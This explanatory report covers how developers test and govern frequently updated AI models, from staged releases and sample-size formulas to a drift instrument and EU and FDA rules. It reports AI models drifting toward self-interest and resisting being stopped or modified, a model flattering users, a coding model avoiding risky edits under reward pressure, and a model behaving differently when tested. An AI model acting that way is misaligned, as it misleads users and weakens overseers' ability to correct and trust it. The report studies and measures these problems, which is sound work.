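In a staged release, the developer gives the model to 1% of users, for example, then 10%, then everyone, with a pause after each step. Rarer failures appear as the number of users grows, and the developer can stop the release before they reach everyone. The pauses help only with problems that appear quickly, though, and even a 1% stage would have covered about five million weekly users at ChatGPT's size in April 2025.

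Engineers monitor the model for as long as it is in use, tracking quantities such as error rates and refusals. Cursor's engineers caught Composer avoiding risky edits this way. Monitoring can reveal a problem that no test anticipated, but only if it changes something the engineers track, and a fault that affects few users barely changes an average.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier checkpoint, stops a fault but can't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. In a live loop, the developer also has to discard the ratings users gave the faulty model, or the next update may reintroduce the fault. If the fault entered fifty updates ago, rolling back also loses the improvements made since then.

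These checks help only if the company acts on a bad result. In May 2025, OpenAI was using its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but it promised to change that after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Such a promise is harder to keep with small, frequent updates, which leave no time for lengthy testing. Deception is also a more obvious reason to stop a launch than excessive praise, which users may like.

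### How many answers a test needs

Serious failures are often rare, so a test needs many answers to detect an increase. Suppose 0.4% of the current model's answers are bad, and the candidate's true rate is 0.9%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, so the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the models don't differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With rates of 0.004 and 0.009, n is about 4,000, and the developer would expect about 16 bad answers from one model and 36 from the other.

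Kaplan (2026) gives the same figure in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and warns that it assumes independent answers. In Kaplan's data, asking several paraphrases of each question multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the figure from 4,000 to as much as 12,000.

Frequent releases make updates harder to check because false alarms add up. A developer who runs the test on 120 harmless updates in a month should expect about six false alarms, and the test would still miss one in five real increases of this size. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the test would then need more answers to catch the same share of real increases.

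Choosing the right users to simulate can help more than asking the model more questions. Suppose all the bad answers go to 2% of users, and the share of those users' answers that are bad rises from 20% to 45%. The overall rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.9%, so an ordinary test needs about 4,000 answers per model to detect the change. A test that simulates only those users needs about 50. This is a strong reason to test with realistic user histories, although the developer has to guess which histories matter.

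### Small losses that add up

A model can pass every comparison with its previous version and still get much worse over many updates. Suppose a developer releases four updates a day, and each lowers a quality score by 0.1%. After 120 updates, or about a month, the score will have fallen by about 11% (0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.887).

No practical test would catch the loss from a single update. If 80% of the original model's answers pass some check, one update lowers that share to 79.92%. By the formula above, detecting that drop takes about 3.9 million answers from each version. After a month the share is about 71%, and detecting the difference from the original takes only about 350 answers from each.

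A developer should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the current one. With 4,000 answers from each version, the accumulated loss would become detectable after about 32 updates, or eight days. Some differences from the older version will be improvements, but a person can look at what changed and decide which ones are.

GitHub's published A/B results for its edit-prediction model compare each release only with the one then in production. Multiplied together, the results for the three 2025 updates imply about 24% more accepted suggestions than with the original model. That figure assumes that each gain survived the next release and that programmers' work stayed the same. Checking it would require testing the third update directly against the original.

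### An instrument for measuring drift

Kaplan's instrument measures changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. One set of 30 questions tests for self-interest by checking whether the model declines chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. A second set of 30 tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate language model classifies each reply as aligned or not.

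Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. To create drift of a known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then compared each model with a version of it trained only on correct answers.

To measure the noise, the first step was to have each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed significantly in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

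The smallest change in self-interest that the instrument could detect was about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off or in Llama. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, which is far too coarse to check one small update.

The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

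| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When three-quarters of its training answers were harmful, Qwen would pass a test with reasoning on and fail badly with reasoning off. At that level, only 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. Kaplan found no sign that the model was forming bad intentions in its reasoning and then concealing them, since its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they need to test every setting that users might get.

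An overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run, the average across seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. A release gate therefore needs a separate limit for each behaviour.

Training on the correct medical answers alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. This is the result most relevant to ordinary updates. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, but they agree with Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that harmless data can weaken refusals.

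Kaplan tested two small models after deliberate fine-tuning but did not test a live product. The questions look like test questions, so a model that behaves differently when tested could go undetected. Even an unchanged model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a developer should run the old and new versions on the same server.

Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model, because its errors largely cancel out when it scores both versions. This is less reassuring for a model that learns from approval, because training may make its answers more agreeable, and a judge that also tends to favour agreeable answers won't detect the problem.

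### Designs that need less checking

Developers can also design the training so that the checks have fewer faults to catch. For example, they can set a minimum score for helpfulness or safety rather than rely on a weighted sum alone. In the earlier business-plan example, a large enough weight on approval made an agreeable answer with a quality score of 0.60 beat a candid one with a score of 0.70. If any answer below 0.65 receives no reward, the candid answer wins regardless of the weight on approval.

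The quality floor has to apply to each answer. If it applied only to the average, a model could score 0.72 with 98% of users and 0.20 with the rest, and still average 0.71. A floor also can't correct an inaccurate quality score, and user approval still determines which of the passing answers is favored. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, a filter was just loose enough for the model to keep becoming more indulgent.

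Another problem is that people often can't judge advice until they have followed it. Delayed ratings address this, but a rating that arrives after 30 days applies to a Composer checkpoint that is up to 144 updates old, so it is poorly suited to training that needs fresh data. It could still be useful in the release gate. A developer could train on quick reactions and check each month whether the versions that did better on those also did better on the delayed ratings. If they didn't, the reward based on quick reactions needs changing.

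Confining an update to one user limits who bad or dishonest feedback can harm, but it requires much more testing. Checking a million personal models with 4,000 answers each would take four billion answers. Testing is easier if developers limit what can vary between users. GitHub is exploring edit suggestions that become more assertive or more restrained depending on how each programmer responds. If only the frequency of suggestions changes, engineers can test the two extremes in advance and allow anything in between. They can't do the same for a chatbot that learns how to talk to a lonely person, because its behavior doesn't vary along such a simple range.

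A slower schedule gives experts time to use each candidate and lets some delayed effects appear. But it also makes it harder to tell which adjustment caused a problem, because OpenAI combines many small ones into each major update. The training data may also be older, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data makes a model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

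The best argument for updating a model frequently is that the developer can fix mistakes quickly. When Composer learned to avoid edits, for example, the engineers could change the reward and deploy a retrained checkpoint within hours. Frequent updates are also smaller, so each one can do less damage before the next one replaces it.

Users are exposed to a fault until developers notice it and fix it, and a fast update cycle mainly shortens the repair time. If a coding agent's mistake annoys people within an hour, a five-hour cycle has an advantage over a five-week one. Saving a few days on the repair makes little difference when harmful advice takes a month to show its effects. A developer with a slow schedule can also roll back a faulty update within a day. A sensible compromise is to release small updates quickly and hold a slower review every week or two that compares the current model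 with a fixed older version.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but the rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant isn't automatically high-risk.

The main technical duty, in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' decisions may never get feedback on good candidates it ranked too low for anyone to review. Developers must also take suitable measures against data poisoning. The article sets no numerical limit for either risk.

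The Act also defines when an update makes a system legally new. Before release, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment.

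CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that updates based on learning from users don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned, assessed and documented them in advance and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

How much protection this gives depends on the plan. A statement that the system will adapt to user feedback would allow almost any change. A promise that accuracy will stay within two points of the assessed version for every demographic group would limit how much accuracy each group could lose over successive updates. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment, and asks regulators for clearer guidance on borderline cases, such as a hiring tool whose performance shifts slightly between groups when a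 company retrains it on the last twelve months of applications.

A planned update can also cause problems in a system that nobody changed. In CERRE's hospital example, one model estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward alarms may become less reliable because their developer validated them with the old estimates.

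These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended article doesn't specify how many small updates amount to a significant change.

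Once the rules apply, providers will also have to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents. According to Recital 155 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring is key to managing the risks of systems that keep learning. Reportable incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights, so a gradual increase in flattery wouldn't qualify unless it led to harm of that kind.

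The framework fits general-purpose chatbots poorly, because they usually have no conformity assessment to use as a baseline. Under separate rules for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if the modification uses roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the European Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold. Computing power is also a weak guide to changes in behaviour, since Kaplan's 6,000 examples were enough to weaken refusals.

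The legal status of A/B tests is also unsettled. The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It sets out a regulated way to run such tests on high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. A strict reading of the Act could make routine A/B tests very burdensome, while a loose one could let companies treat large public trials as research.

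### US rules for planned changes to medical AI

The United States has a more specific procedure for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

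Suppose a program that detects tumours in scans learns from radiologists' corrections. The manufacturer's update plan might allow a new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans that are never used for training. The same limit would apply to every update, and biopsies could confirm which scans showed tumours. A chatbot company could voluntarily publish a similar plan, with limits on refusals, factual errors and flattery, but it would have no test comparable to a biopsy for settling whether the chatbot's personal advice was good.
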